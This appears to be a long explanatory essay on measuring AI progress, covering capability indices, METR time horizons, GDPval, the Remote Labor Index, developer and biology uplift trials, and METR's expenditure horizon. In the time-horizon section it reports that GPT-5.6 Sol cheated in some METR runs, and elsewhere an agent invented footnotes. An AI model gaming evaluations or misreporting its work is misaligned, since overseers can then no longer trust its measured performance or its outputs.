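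Lewis says his evidence is far from conclusive. The newer benchmarks may really be better at separating models, in which case the formula would account for their steeper slopes correctly. WeirdML shows no acceleration, as he would expect, but it is only one benchmark. The original finding also calls for some caution, because when Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data with no acceleration, it detected one 38% of the time on average.

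Time horizons have real units, but Lewis doesn't think this makes them a scale of capability. The corrected horizons for Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which were released less than three months apart, are 293 and 719 minutes. If every extra minute represented the same improvement, AI would have improved more between these two models than from the first computers to Opus 4.5, which hardly anyone would accept.

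Taking logarithms avoids this conclusion. Lewis finds that each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about six percentage points of METR's raw score, the share of tasks a model completes. If METR had reported percentages instead, the exponential trend would be nearly a straight line. He suggests that the trend is exponential partly because the time people need grows exponentially as a task gets harder for them. A mathematics student might need a few hours for a problem that would take someone with only school mathematics weeks of study, but that doesn't make the student a hundred times as good at mathematics.

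### Judging a scale by what it predicts

A commenter on Lewis's essay, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, gives what is probably the best reply. Engineers choose an outcome they care about, build a model that predicts it from something they can measure, and keep checking whether the predictions are right. A measure can be useful in this way even if nobody can prove that its units are equal.

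The index has passed one test of this kind. Ho and colleagues used about 60% of the models with METR horizons to fit a formula and tried it on the rest:

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

Here *C* is capability on the original scale, before Epoch AI converted it to the current one. The index explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Single benchmarks usually explained less, with a median of 62%. SWE-bench Verified did worse than guessing the average for every model, even though METR's suite consists largely of software tasks.

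Under this formula, the horizon doubles when *C* rises by 0.693 / 3.69, or 0.188. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 apart on the original scale and 20 points apart on the current one, so 0.188 is about 4.5 index points. Epoch AI writes in its *FAQ* that a gain of five points roughly matched one doubling of METR's time horizon when the index was launched, but doesn't specify whether it means the 50% or the 80% horizon.

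On METR's original suite, the rule fits the 50% horizon well over a long period. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the horizon rose from 5.4 to 138 minutes (4.7 doublings) and the index rose by 23.8 points, which is 5.1 points per doubling. But on the suite METR introduced in January 2026, the same two models have horizons of 3.5 and 214 minutes, so METR's change of tasks lowered the figure by about a fifth, to 4.0 points per doubling.

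The rule is less reliable for individual models. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both have index values of 150.0, but on the January suite their 50% horizons were 214 and 320 minutes. The difference may be because Claude models tend to be better at coding than other models with similar overall scores.

Comparing Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 tests the rule on both horizons. Opus 4.6 scores five points higher on the index, so the rule predicts that each horizon will double. The 50% horizon rose by a factor of 2.5, or 1.3 doublings. The 80% horizon rose by a factor of only about 1.4, or half a doubling. At that rate, it would take ten index points to double, not five. One pair of models can't disprove the rule, especially since both measurements are uncertain. But this comparison gives little reason to apply the rule to the 80% horizon, which matters more to people who need reliable work.

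GPT-5.6 Sol should have been a better test of the rule because it came after it. Its index value is six points above that of Opus 4.6, so at four to five points per doubling, its 50% horizon should be about 28 to 34 hours. METR estimated 11 hours when it counted cheating as failure and 71 hours when it excluded runs with cheating. The prediction falls between these two estimates, so it is hard to say whether the rule worked.

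Errors in the rule also matter more in long forecasts. Ho and colleagues extended the trend to October 2028, when they expected a capability of about 4.4 on their original scale. Their formula converts this into roughly 1,900 hours, nearly a work-year. The paper gives the horizon as 17 weeks, apparently counting all 168 hours in each week, so a reader who assumed 40-hour weeks would greatly underestimate the forecast.

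For practical purposes, the reply to Lewis is convincing. Someone who wants a rough estimate of a model's time horizon can use the index without deciding whether its points are equal units of capability. But a successful prediction doesn't show that the points are equal units. If the index predicts the logarithm of the horizon, an exponential version of the index would predict the horizon equally well, and progress that looks steady on the original index would look explosive on the exponential version. So anyone who claims that AI is improving "twice as fast" needs to say what they are measuring, such as index points per year or doublings of the horizon.

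The horizon is also just another test result, and most people care more about effects outside the test. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) raises the possibility of linking index points to AI companies' revenue. Lewis also thinks economic measures are the least bad option, because people already know why money matters. But extending a trend too far can give absurd results even when the measure has clear units. Another commenter on his essay notes that if Anthropic's revenue growth continued, its revenue would equal the rest of the world's economic output in about three years.

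## Measuring what share of economic work AI can do

*Economic task coverage* is the share of tasks in an occupation or an economy that AI can do, or that people use it for, by a stated standard. People use the word *coverage* for measures based on raters' opinions about job descriptions, counts of what people ask a chatbot to do, and experts' verdicts on finished work. A claim that AI can do 40% of the work in an economy could be based on any of the three, and the same occupation can have high coverage by one standard and very low coverage by another.

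### Exposure ratings and usage records

Exposure ratings are opinions based on job descriptions. In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Eloundou, Manning and colleagues had people and GPT-4 rate task descriptions from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. A task counted as exposed if a language model, alone or with extra software built around it, could at least halve the time a person needs without lowering the quality. They estimated that language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of about 80% of US workers, and at least half of the tasks of about 19%.

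Nobody tested a model on those tasks, so the ratings are predictions about how much time AI would save. If AI halved the time for every task in an occupation, exposure would be 100%, but people would still spend half as many hours on the work as before.

The Anthropic Economic Index measures how people use Anthropic's Claude models by matching conversations to O*NET tasks. The first edition, in February 2025, found that in about 36% of occupations, people used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks. This shows that people tried AI on those tasks, but it doesn't by itself show whether the results were good or how much of each task Claude did. For example, a lawyer working on a contract might ask Claude to draft all of it or only to suggest a synonym. An occupation can also have low coverage because its members use another company's model or because their employers forbid AI.

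### GDPval

New technologies can take decades to spread through an economy, so usage records may lag far behind what AI can do. For this reason, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) test models directly in *GDPval*, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, named after gross domestic product (GDP).

In each of the nine sectors that contribute more than 5% of US GDP, the team looked for the five mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages. GPT-4o classified every O*NET task as digital or not, and an occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, weighted by relevance, importance and frequency. This produced 44 occupations, including social workers, film editors and concierges, and the people in them together earn about $3 trillion a year. Those wages cover all the work these people do, and GDPval tests only a small sample of that work.

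Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, or 1,320 in all, based on their own work. In one, an audio technician has to draw a one-page stage plan for a touring band, showing every microphone and loudspeaker, with numbered lists of inputs and outputs. The professionals estimated that a task takes about seven hours on average. The median is four hours, and the longest task takes 605 hours.

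To grade a model, another expert from the same occupation gets the request, any reference files, and two or more unlabeled pieces of finished work. The expert ranks them, which takes more than an hour on average. The model *wins* if the grader prefers its version to the professional's and *ties* if the grader considers them equally good. For the main results, OpenAI used 220 of the tasks and collected nine comparisons per model on each. Graders may sometimes have guessed which version came from a model, since Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

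When the benchmark launched in September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with 47.6% wins or ties. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026, with 60% wins and 14% ties. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Because ties count in the model's favour, a model that equals the experts would win or tie more than 50% of comparisons. If graders call 14% of comparisons a tie, two equally good workers would each get 57% wins or ties. GPT-5.5 scores well above any such parity level, and Claude Opus 4.1 scored below it.

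Presentation accounts for some of these scores. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that models do much worse against experts on plain text than on formatted files. Patwardhan and colleagues raised GPT-5's win rate by five percentage points with a prompt that told it, among other things, to check its layouts. Customers care about layout, but good formatting can also hide a weak argument.

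OpenAI left GDPval out of the results it published for GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis still runs a version of the benchmark, but it compares models with each other rather than with professionals, so it doesn't show how often a model would beat an expert. It reports Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often each will win. In Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, Claude Opus 5.5 led in late November with a rating of 1866, while the reference model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, is fixed at 1600. On the usual Elo scale, that 266-point gap means Opus 5.5 should win about 82% of comparisons between the two.

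### The Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, a data company, built the Remote Labor Index (RLI) mostly from whole projects that freelancers had completed for clients. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (*Remote Labor Index*, 2025) recruited 358 freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, and bought samples of their past work for $41 each on average. They added some projects from other sources and removed unsuitable ones, leaving 240.

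Each project has a brief, input files, and the work the professional delivered. For one project, the freelancer spent 60 hours using photographs of a set of earbuds to make a 3D model and five product animations. Projects took 28.9 hours and cost $633 on average, but the medians were 11.5 hours and $200.

The RLI covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. The team excluded projects that require physical labor, teamwork or conversations with the client. They also excluded work that evaluators couldn't easily judge in a web browser, such as the server side of a website. This removed some of the programming that AI does best and left many projects in design, video, audio and architecture.

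Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's. The AI counts as completing a project if most of them judge that its work satisfies the brief at least as well as the freelancer's and that a "reasonable client" would accept it. The *automation rate* is the share of projects the AI completes.

The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that they can recognise acceptable work. Nearly all the projects failed, and two evaluators who each accepted 2.5% of them at random would agree 95% of the time.

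At launch, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, which amounts to six projects. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the agents' deliverables, missing parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%. Some videos were far too short, including one that ran eight seconds when the client wanted eight minutes.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports automation rates of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% (38 projects) for Claude Fable 5. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1% for Fable 5, a difference of less than one project.

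Some of the improvement since launch comes from better elicitation. Brand and Burnham say the original tests had a one-hour limit and little of the relevant software. The new ones allow up to 24 hours, provide more than 30 professional programs, and add a second agent that criticises the work until it approves it or the budget runs out. The comparison between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 is fairer because both used this set-up, although Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project and Opus 4.8 had $50. Fable 5 also costs more per token, so its budget bought less than three times as many tokens.

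The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace the human evaluators with an AI judge. The judge gave GPT-5.5 an automation rate of 17.9%, nearly three times the rate human evaluators gave. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and untextured. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and inspect it, which current agents are still bad at.

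### Why one model scores 85% and 6%

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Average human time | about 7 hours | 28.9 hours |
| Typical output | documents, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, video, audio, designs |
| What counts as success | an expert prefers the AI's work or calls it a tie | a reasonable client would accept it, and it is at least as good as the freelancer's |
| Best score at launch | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus) |
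| Recent best score | 84.9% (GPT-5.5) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5) |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 6.3% |

GPT-5.5 matches or beats professionals on most GDPval tasks but completes only 15 of the 240 RLI projects. The greater length of RLI projects doesn't seem to explain the gap, because the Center for AI Safety found that models succeed about as often on the long projects as on the short ones. Agents can finish in minutes some illustrations that would take a person hours, but they can't transcribe a short piece of music that a skilled musician could write down quickly.

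A better explanation is that many RLI projects have several parts, and one bad part can make the whole project fail. Most GDPval tasks require only a single file. A client who orders a floor plan, furniture layouts and pictures of the new bathroom needs all of them, and they have to show the same room. If a model got each part right 85% of the time, independently, it would complete 38% of six-part projects. It would take about 17 parts to bring the rate down to 6%, so this can't be the only reason.

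Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a 2026 benchmark, shows a similar pattern for other kinds of work. Its 122 public tasks are based on long professional workflows in 55 sub-industries. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with an average score of 77.4% but passes only 45.9% of the tasks. The average appears to include credit for partly finished work. The top five systems are only five tasks apart, so the ranking is less informative.

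The kind of output probably matters most. Models are much better at text and spreadsheets than at work they have to check by looking or listening. An agent can check a spreadsheet by adding up a column again, but it may not notice that a house has a different roof in each picture.

The two benchmarks also have different standards, though this has less effect than one might expect. GDPval is scored by preference, so the AI's work can win when neither version is fit to use, or lose when it is perfectly usable. When OpenAI had other experts review the GPT-5 work that had lost, they rated only about 29% of it as bad or worse. GPT-5 had lost about 61% of its comparisons, so roughly 18% of all its work was unfit for use. If GDPval had tested only whether the work was acceptable, GPT-5 would have scored about 82%, more than twice its actual score. The RLI is harder partly because it requires the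 AI's work to be both acceptable and as good as the freelancer's.

Both benchmarks supply the necessary information in advance, so this doesn't explain the difference between them. But it helps explain why a system can score well on either and still do poorly in an office, where a worker has to find out which files matter and what the boss wants. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut their prompts to 42% of the original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. APEX-Agents, a benchmark of work in banking, consulting and law, hides the relevant files among irrelevant ones. Its tasks take people only about two hours, but Brand and Burnham report that in February 2026 the best score on it was 30%, compared with 74% on GDPval.

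### Mistakes and checking

A win rate counts a slightly dull report and a recommendation to commit fraud as equal losses. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losses on GDPval as catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and insults to customers. That is about one in 55 of all the tasks it did.

An expert's time on one of these tasks costs $361 on average. If a company used GPT-5's work without checking it, and catastrophic mistakes cost more than about $20,000 each on average, those mistakes would cost the company more than it saved, even if the model were free. GPT-5.5 loses to experts far less often. If the same share of its losses were catastrophic, it would make one such mistake in about 220 tasks, and the break-even cost would rise to about $80,000. That risk may be acceptable for a stage plan but not for medical advice.

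The company could have an expert check everything, but checking takes time too. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that an expert needs 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review the model's attempt. In their simplest scenario, the expert reviews one attempt and does the whole task alone if the attempt isn't good enough. With GPT-5's success rate of 39% and about 4.5 minutes for the model to run, the average time is:

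4.5 + 109 + (0.61 × 404) ≈ 360 minutes

GPT-5 produces its work 90 times as fast as the expert, but using it saves the expert only about 11% of their time. At GPT-5.5's success rate, the expert would need about 175 minutes by the same formula, 2.3 times as fast as working alone. These savings are calculated, not measured in an experiment with real workers, and the calculation assumes that the expert notices every failure.

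### Seven tasks out of ten

Even if we knew exactly which tasks AI can do, we would still have to decide how to add them up. Suppose an insurance company employs an assessor who inspects damaged houses. Her job has ten tasks, and AI can do seven of them reliably. Each task's hourly rate is what the company would pay someone hired only for that task.

| Task | Hours a week | Hourly rate | Can AI do it? |
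|---|---|---|---|
| Sort new claims | 1 | $25 | yes |
| Look up policies | 1 | $25 | yes |
| Arrange visits | 1 | $25 | yes |
| Type up notes | 2 | $25 | yes |
| Label photographs | 2 | $25 | yes |
| Draft reports | 4 | $25 | yes |
| Update the files | 1 | $25 | yes |
| Inspect the damage | 16 | $50 | no |
| Decide what caused it | 8 | $75 | no |
| Agree a settlement with the owner | 4 | $75 | no |

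Suppose AI can do 70% of the tasks in a worker's 40-hour week. Those tasks take 12 hours, so coverage by hours is 30%. They account for $300 of the $2,000 that the week's work would cost, so coverage by wages is 15%.

If every claim needs an inspection, a decision about the cause and a settlement, AI can't complete a single claim without the adjuster. None of the three percentages shows this, because it depends on which tasks each claim requires. If most claims were so small that the company paid them without a visit, AI might be able to handle most of them by doing the same seven tasks.

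The assessor's job could still change a lot. If AI did the seven tasks it can do without needing any of her time, each claim would take her 70% as long, and she could handle 43% more claims a week. If the number of claims stayed the same, seven assessors could do the work of ten, so a company can need fewer people even though AI can't do anyone's whole job.

Weighting projects by what clients paid, rather than counting them equally, more than halves Manus's coverage of the RLI. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects at launch, but clients had paid only $1,720 for those projects, or 1.2% of the $143,991 they paid for the whole set.

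### Epoch AI's objection

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) argues that benchmarks are poor leading indicators of job automation. Testers want benchmarks they can run quickly and often, so they choose tidy tasks with clear endings, but real jobs are full of untidy ones. The article's main example is GDPval, on which GPT-5.2 matched human experts within months of the benchmark's release, while AI's effect on the economy remained small.

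The example gives the objection less support than it seems to, for two reasons. First, a leading indicator is supposed to move before the thing it predicts, so a gap of a few months between high scores and economic effects could mean that companies are slow to adopt AI. OpenAI designed GDPval on that assumption. Second, experts produced GDPval's official scores and spent more than an hour on each comparison, so the need for quick automatic grading can't explain why its tasks are tidy. But the objection doesn't depend on the example, because GDPval leaves out tasks that require conversation, company software or unwritten knowledge, and its scores can't show how AI would do on them.

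Epoch AI proposes that people test AI on their own jobs by picking three tasks they do regularly, spending a little time getting an AI system to do each one, writing down where it fails, and forecasting when it will succeed. Repeating the test later shows how fast AI is improving at that job. The test is less rigorous than a benchmark, but the tasks are real and the person judging the result knows whether they would use it.

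The article's author tried this in February 2026 with three tasks from his work:

- **Rebuild an interactive website for an economic model.** Claude Code made a working site, but many of its predictions were wrong and some features were missing. The author gave AI a 10% chance of succeeding by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by late 2027.
- **Write an article from supplied data.** After two rounds of feedback with about forty comments, Claude Opus 4.5's draft still had so many small errors that he preferred to start again. He gave AI a 5% chance by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by around the end of 2028.
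- **Publish a finished article on two websites.** This is two hours of tedious copying for a person. One agent struggled to copy the text at all, and another copied it but invented the footnotes. He gave AI a 10% chance by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by mid-2028.

These results reflect one person's judgement of early 2026 models. He spent 30 to 60 minutes on each task and chose tasks he expected to be difficult. Someone with more practice might have got better results from the same models. Epoch AI therefore suggests that lawyers, economists, mathematicians and others run the same test in their own fields.

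The author doesn't expect to lose his job when AI can do all three tasks, because he would move on to whatever AI still couldn't do. For example, his colleagues write questions before podcast interviews. If Claude wrote better ones, they would still have to follow up on unexpected answers during the recording. How often this can happen is hard to predict, because people often don't notice that a task is essential until everything around it has become easy. Brand and Burnham similarly expect that if models reach the top of GDPval and the RLI, workers will spend less time on the tasks themselves and more on planning, delegating and checking the results.

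## Experiments on how far AI helps or replaces people

A benchmark can show that AI does a task well on its own, but not whether people get more done when they use it. To test this, researchers compare people working with AI to people working without it, and call the difference in speed or output *uplift*. In a randomized controlled trial, they randomly choose who gets AI, or which tasks people can use it for, so the groups being compared are unlikely to differ in other important ways.

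### The trial of early 2025

The best-known trial of AI's effect on programmers used models that are now long out of date. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial with 16 programmers who had worked on their large open-source projects for an average of five years. Each programmer listed real tasks that the project needed and forecast how long every task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. They did 246 tasks, which took about two hours each. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in the code editor Cursor, but they were free not to use AI at all.

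Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI, with a 95% interval of 2% to 39%. The programmers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts were even further off, with economists predicting a cut of 39% and machine-learning researchers a cut of 38%.

Earlier experiments mostly found that AI helps. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024) describes a company trial in which developers who used AI were about 21% faster. Becker and colleagues point out that such experiments often use artificial tasks, which a programmer can do without knowing much about a particular project.

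Their own participants knew their projects extremely well. Becker (2025), in the talk *Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality*, explains how this familiarity could make AI a hindrance. A programmer who already knows the solution may only have to type it. Explaining it to an AI system takes longer, and the programmer also has to check the result. Becker guesses that AI code would have to be right 95–99% of the time before people could accept it without careful checking. Handing over part of a job can also take extra time if the programmer has to work out what the AI did before starting the next part.

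The trial provides little evidence about current tools, whose time horizons are more than ten times as long as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. The programmers' misjudgement of their own speed is probably more relevant today, because many claims about AI's benefits still rely on such estimates.

### Code that passes tests but isn't accepted

The slowdown was surprising partly because the best models of the time could solve 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified problems on their own. That benchmark accepts any fix that passes its automatic tests, but the programmers in the trial had to satisfy their projects' reviewers.

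METR (2026) measured this difference by asking four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects to review 296 AI-written fixes for benchmark problems. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each fix. They also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68% of them. Since reviewers can evidently disagree about good code, METR divides the agents' approval rates by 0.68, so an agent with a 34% approval rate gets an adjusted score of 50%.

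On average, the adjusted score was 24 percentage points lower than the automatic test score, and the unadjusted score was 35 points lower. These gaps imply that agents passed the tests on a little under 60% of the problems, and that maintainers would have accepted their fixes on about 23%, or about a third after the adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the fixes that pass.

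Some of the rejected fixes worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke another part of the program or didn't solve the problem at all.

The true gap may be smaller, because METR assumed that maintainers would reject every fix that failed the tests. In a small check of 27 problems, METR found only one where the tests had wrongly rejected a good fix. But OpenAI found serious faults in most of the hard problems it audited, so there may be more such cases.

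The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agents had only one attempt at each fix, while a human programmer can usually revise a fix after a reviewer comments on it. Better instructions or a round of feedback might have closed much of the gap, so the study doesn't show that agents can't write acceptable code. But the benchmark score was far too high as a prediction of how many first attempts a project could accept.

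### Why METR changed its trial

In August 2025 METR started a second trial, in which ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took the original programmers 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new programmers 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more), though both intervals include no effect.

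METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join a study that required them to do half their tasks without it. Of those who joined, 30–50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without.

Suppose a programmer has ten tasks. Eight take two hours each, with or without AI, and the other two each take two hours with AI and 20 without. AI reduces the total from 56 hours to 20, a saving of 64%. But if the programmer submits only the first eight tasks to a trial, the trial will show no saving.

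METR cut pay from $150 an hour in the first trial to $50 in the second, which probably made this problem worse. Time was also harder to measure, because some programmers ran several agents at once or worked on something else while an agent was busy. One programmer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI.

An outside analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), tries to estimate how much the missing tasks and programmers matter. The trial as a whole showed a speed-up of about 6%, and the analysis raises this to 20% by assuming large benefits for the missing programmers. It uses these assumptions to explore how large the selection effect could be, and doesn't present 20% as a best guess.

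METR therefore decided to change the design. It could run a shorter, more intensive trial with higher pay, or give everyone the same fixed tasks. It could also assign each programmer to work either always or never with AI. Programmers could then no longer hold back particular tasks, but those who most want to use AI would be even less likely to take part.

In May, METR (2026) published a survey of 349 programmers, researchers and other technical workers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents' median estimates of how much more valuable AI made their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question.

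There are good reasons to doubt these answers. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about value. METR could inspect public work by two of them and is confident that both exaggerated.

Respondents also thought AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the programmers in the first trial were working more slowly with it. The two groups were different people doing different work, so both results could be right. To check self-reports properly, researchers need estimates and measurements from the same people, and the first trial is the only field experiment METR knows of that has both.

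### Old tasks, new tasks and value

People can be right about how much time AI saves them and still overestimate how much more they achieve. When AI makes some tasks cheaper, people do more of them, and METR (2026) distinguishes three measures of uplift that treat this change differently:

- **Uplift on old tasks** is how many times faster AI makes the work people did before they had it.
- **Uplift on new tasks** is how many times longer their current work would take without AI.
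- **Uplift in value** is how many times more valuable their output is for the same hours of work.

In one of METR's examples, a programmer can write documents or make changes to code. A document takes an hour with or without AI. A code change takes five hours without AI and one hour with it. If the programmer works an eight-hour day and always spends half of it on each kind of task, a day's output is:

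| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 4 | 4 |
| Code changes | 0.8 | 4 |

The old tasks took eight hours without AI. With AI, they would take 4 × 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 4.8 hours:

uplift on old tasks = 8 / 4.8 = 1.67, or 67%

The new tasks take eight hours with AI. Without it, they would take 4 × 1 + 4 × 5 = 24 hours:

uplift on new tasks = 24 / 8 = 3, or 200%

To calculate the uplift in value, we have to decide what the work is worth. METR assumes that value is the square root of documents times code changes, which means that a balanced mix is worth more than a pile of either one:

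uplift in value = √(4 × 4) / √(4 × 0.8) = 2.24, or 124%

Today's work would have taken the programmer three times as long without AI. But the programmer would never have spent 20 hours on those four code changes, and the company gets only 2.24 times as much value. METR calls things people do only because AI has made them quick "Cadillac tasks". For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard that would have taken days to program by hand but adds little to the project.

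The same problem affects estimates for the whole economy. Tamkin and McCrory (2025) estimated that Claude could raise productivity by about 17%, assuming it saves 80% of the time on tasks that account for 11% of work by wages. METR thinks this is probably too high, because people tend to bring Claude the particular jobs it speeds up most. Claude might translate one paragraph five times as fast as a person without speeding up all of a translator's work that much.

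Value uplift falls between the other two measures only if people choose their tasks well and know how much AI helps with each. The 2025 trial suggests that they often don't. Someone who wrongly believes that AI is good at a task may spend more time on it and produce less value than before.

### The expenditure horizon

All these measures treat AI as an assistant. In July 2026, METR (2026) proposed a way to compare an agent working alone with a person on the same budget. The *expenditure horizon* is the budget at which both achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more on smaller budgets, and the person achieves more on larger ones.

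The expenditure horizon assumes that agents make quick progress at first and then fall behind people. METR compares this to picking apples. An agent quickly collects the apples on the low branches, but running it again doesn't help much because it can't reach the higher ones. A person picks more slowly but can keep going. If agents stop falling behind at large budgets, there will be no crossing point and the expenditure horizon will be meaningless.

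METR calculated expenditure horizons for the six models it had run on the NanoGPT speedrun, the model-training contest described earlier. It estimated that a 1% gain in speed costs about $2,500 when people do the work, based on 16 hours at $150 an hour. The agents' costs include the models and the computers used for their experiments.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, so their expenditure horizons were $0. The other four models had horizons from $600 to $3,300. GPT-5.5's was $2,300, and Claude Opus 4.8's was the highest. This means that the first $3,300 spent on Opus 4.8 produced a gain of about 1.3%, the same as $3,300 of human work. Opus 4.8 improved very little after that, reaching a total gain of about 1.5%. At the estimated human rate, $10,000 would produce a gain of 4%.

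A company that can use both an AI agent and people should switch to people before it reaches the horizon. It should switch as soon as the next dollar would buy more progress from a person than from the agent, even if the agent is still ahead overall.

These budgets are small compared with the 1,650 hours of work, worth about $250,000, that METR estimates people have put into the contest. That estimate is well below the 5,600 hours calculated earlier from the recent rate because early on, when contributors could mostly borrow known techniques, each 1% gain cost only around $200.

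The expenditure horizon also depends heavily on the estimated cost of human work:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

If people were two and a half times as efficient as METR assumes, Opus 4.8's horizon would be 27 times shorter, and GPT-5.5 would be slightly ahead. The horizons are therefore rough estimates, even though the agents' progress in the test was fairly clear.

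The contest's maintainer judged that about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's came from changes worth accepting. Some of the other changes were tuned so closely to the contest's exact target that they would probably fail elsewhere.

The set-up also put the agents at some disadvantage. Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks the agents used their computers inefficiently, although it doesn't expect a cheaper set-up to change the horizons dramatically. The starting program already contained some improvements made by AI, which left fewer easy ones to find. METR had tried an older starting point, but the models had memorized some of the improvements people had made since.

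The Decoder notes that the test didn't include Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5. It also didn't include people working with agents, who might achieve more for the same money than people or agents could alone.

### The biology trial

Strong test results can fail to predict how much AI helps people in fields other than software, too. By 2025, AI models were outscoring experts on written biology tests, including questions about how to fix failed experiments. This raised the concern that AI could help untrained people make dangerous viruses. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with real laboratory work.

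Researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The participants worked alone on five tasks that represent stages in producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen group of 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

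The main outcome was whether a person completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

Too few people in either group succeeded for the trial to rule out an effect of AI. Hong and colleagues had planned it assuming that 40% would succeed with AI and 19% without. They calculate that, at the success rate they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

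Other results suggest a modest benefit. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, though this difference could be due to chance. Hong and colleagues also combined all the tasks in one analysis and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it is weaker evidence than the main outcome.

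The written tests may have been misleading because experts wrote the questions. A beginner may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. The models gave wrong answers, especially about which materials to use in one of the harder tasks. Much of the work also depends on seeing how to do something, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model. Four in ten people in the AI group never gave a model a picture, though the models could have examined photographs of their work.

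The trial doesn't show how much newer models would help beginners. Participants mostly had models such as OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available partway through. A model that made fewer mistakes, or prompted users for a photograph when one was needed, might help them much more. We can't estimate its effect from higher test scores, because the trial's results are a reason to doubt that scores predict success in the laboratory.

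The trial doesn't measure the most help that even 2025 models could give, because participants had only four hours of training in using them and no specialised biology software or automated equipment. In other ways their work was easier than a real attempt would be, since they had a fully equipped laboratory and never had to combine the stages into one project.

A new trial would need current models and many more people. If about 7% of beginners succeed without AI, a standard calculation suggests that each group would need roughly 300 people, four times as many as in 2025, for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

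## What AI companies' records of real work show

Researchers at AI companies now give agents so much of their daily work that the companies can count how often the agents succeed. These records cover tasks that somebody needed done, with the missing information and faulty tools that are common in ordinary workplaces. But the researchers chose which tasks to hand over, and for most tasks the companies have only estimated how long a person would have taken.

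### How OpenAI counted successes

In September 2026, OpenAI published success rates for AI agents on tasks set by its researchers, and it updated the rates in November. For the September report, an AI classifier judged whether the agents had done what the researchers asked. OpenAI sorted the tasks by the estimated time a person would need and left out those with uncertain outcomes. It counted everyone in its research organization as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

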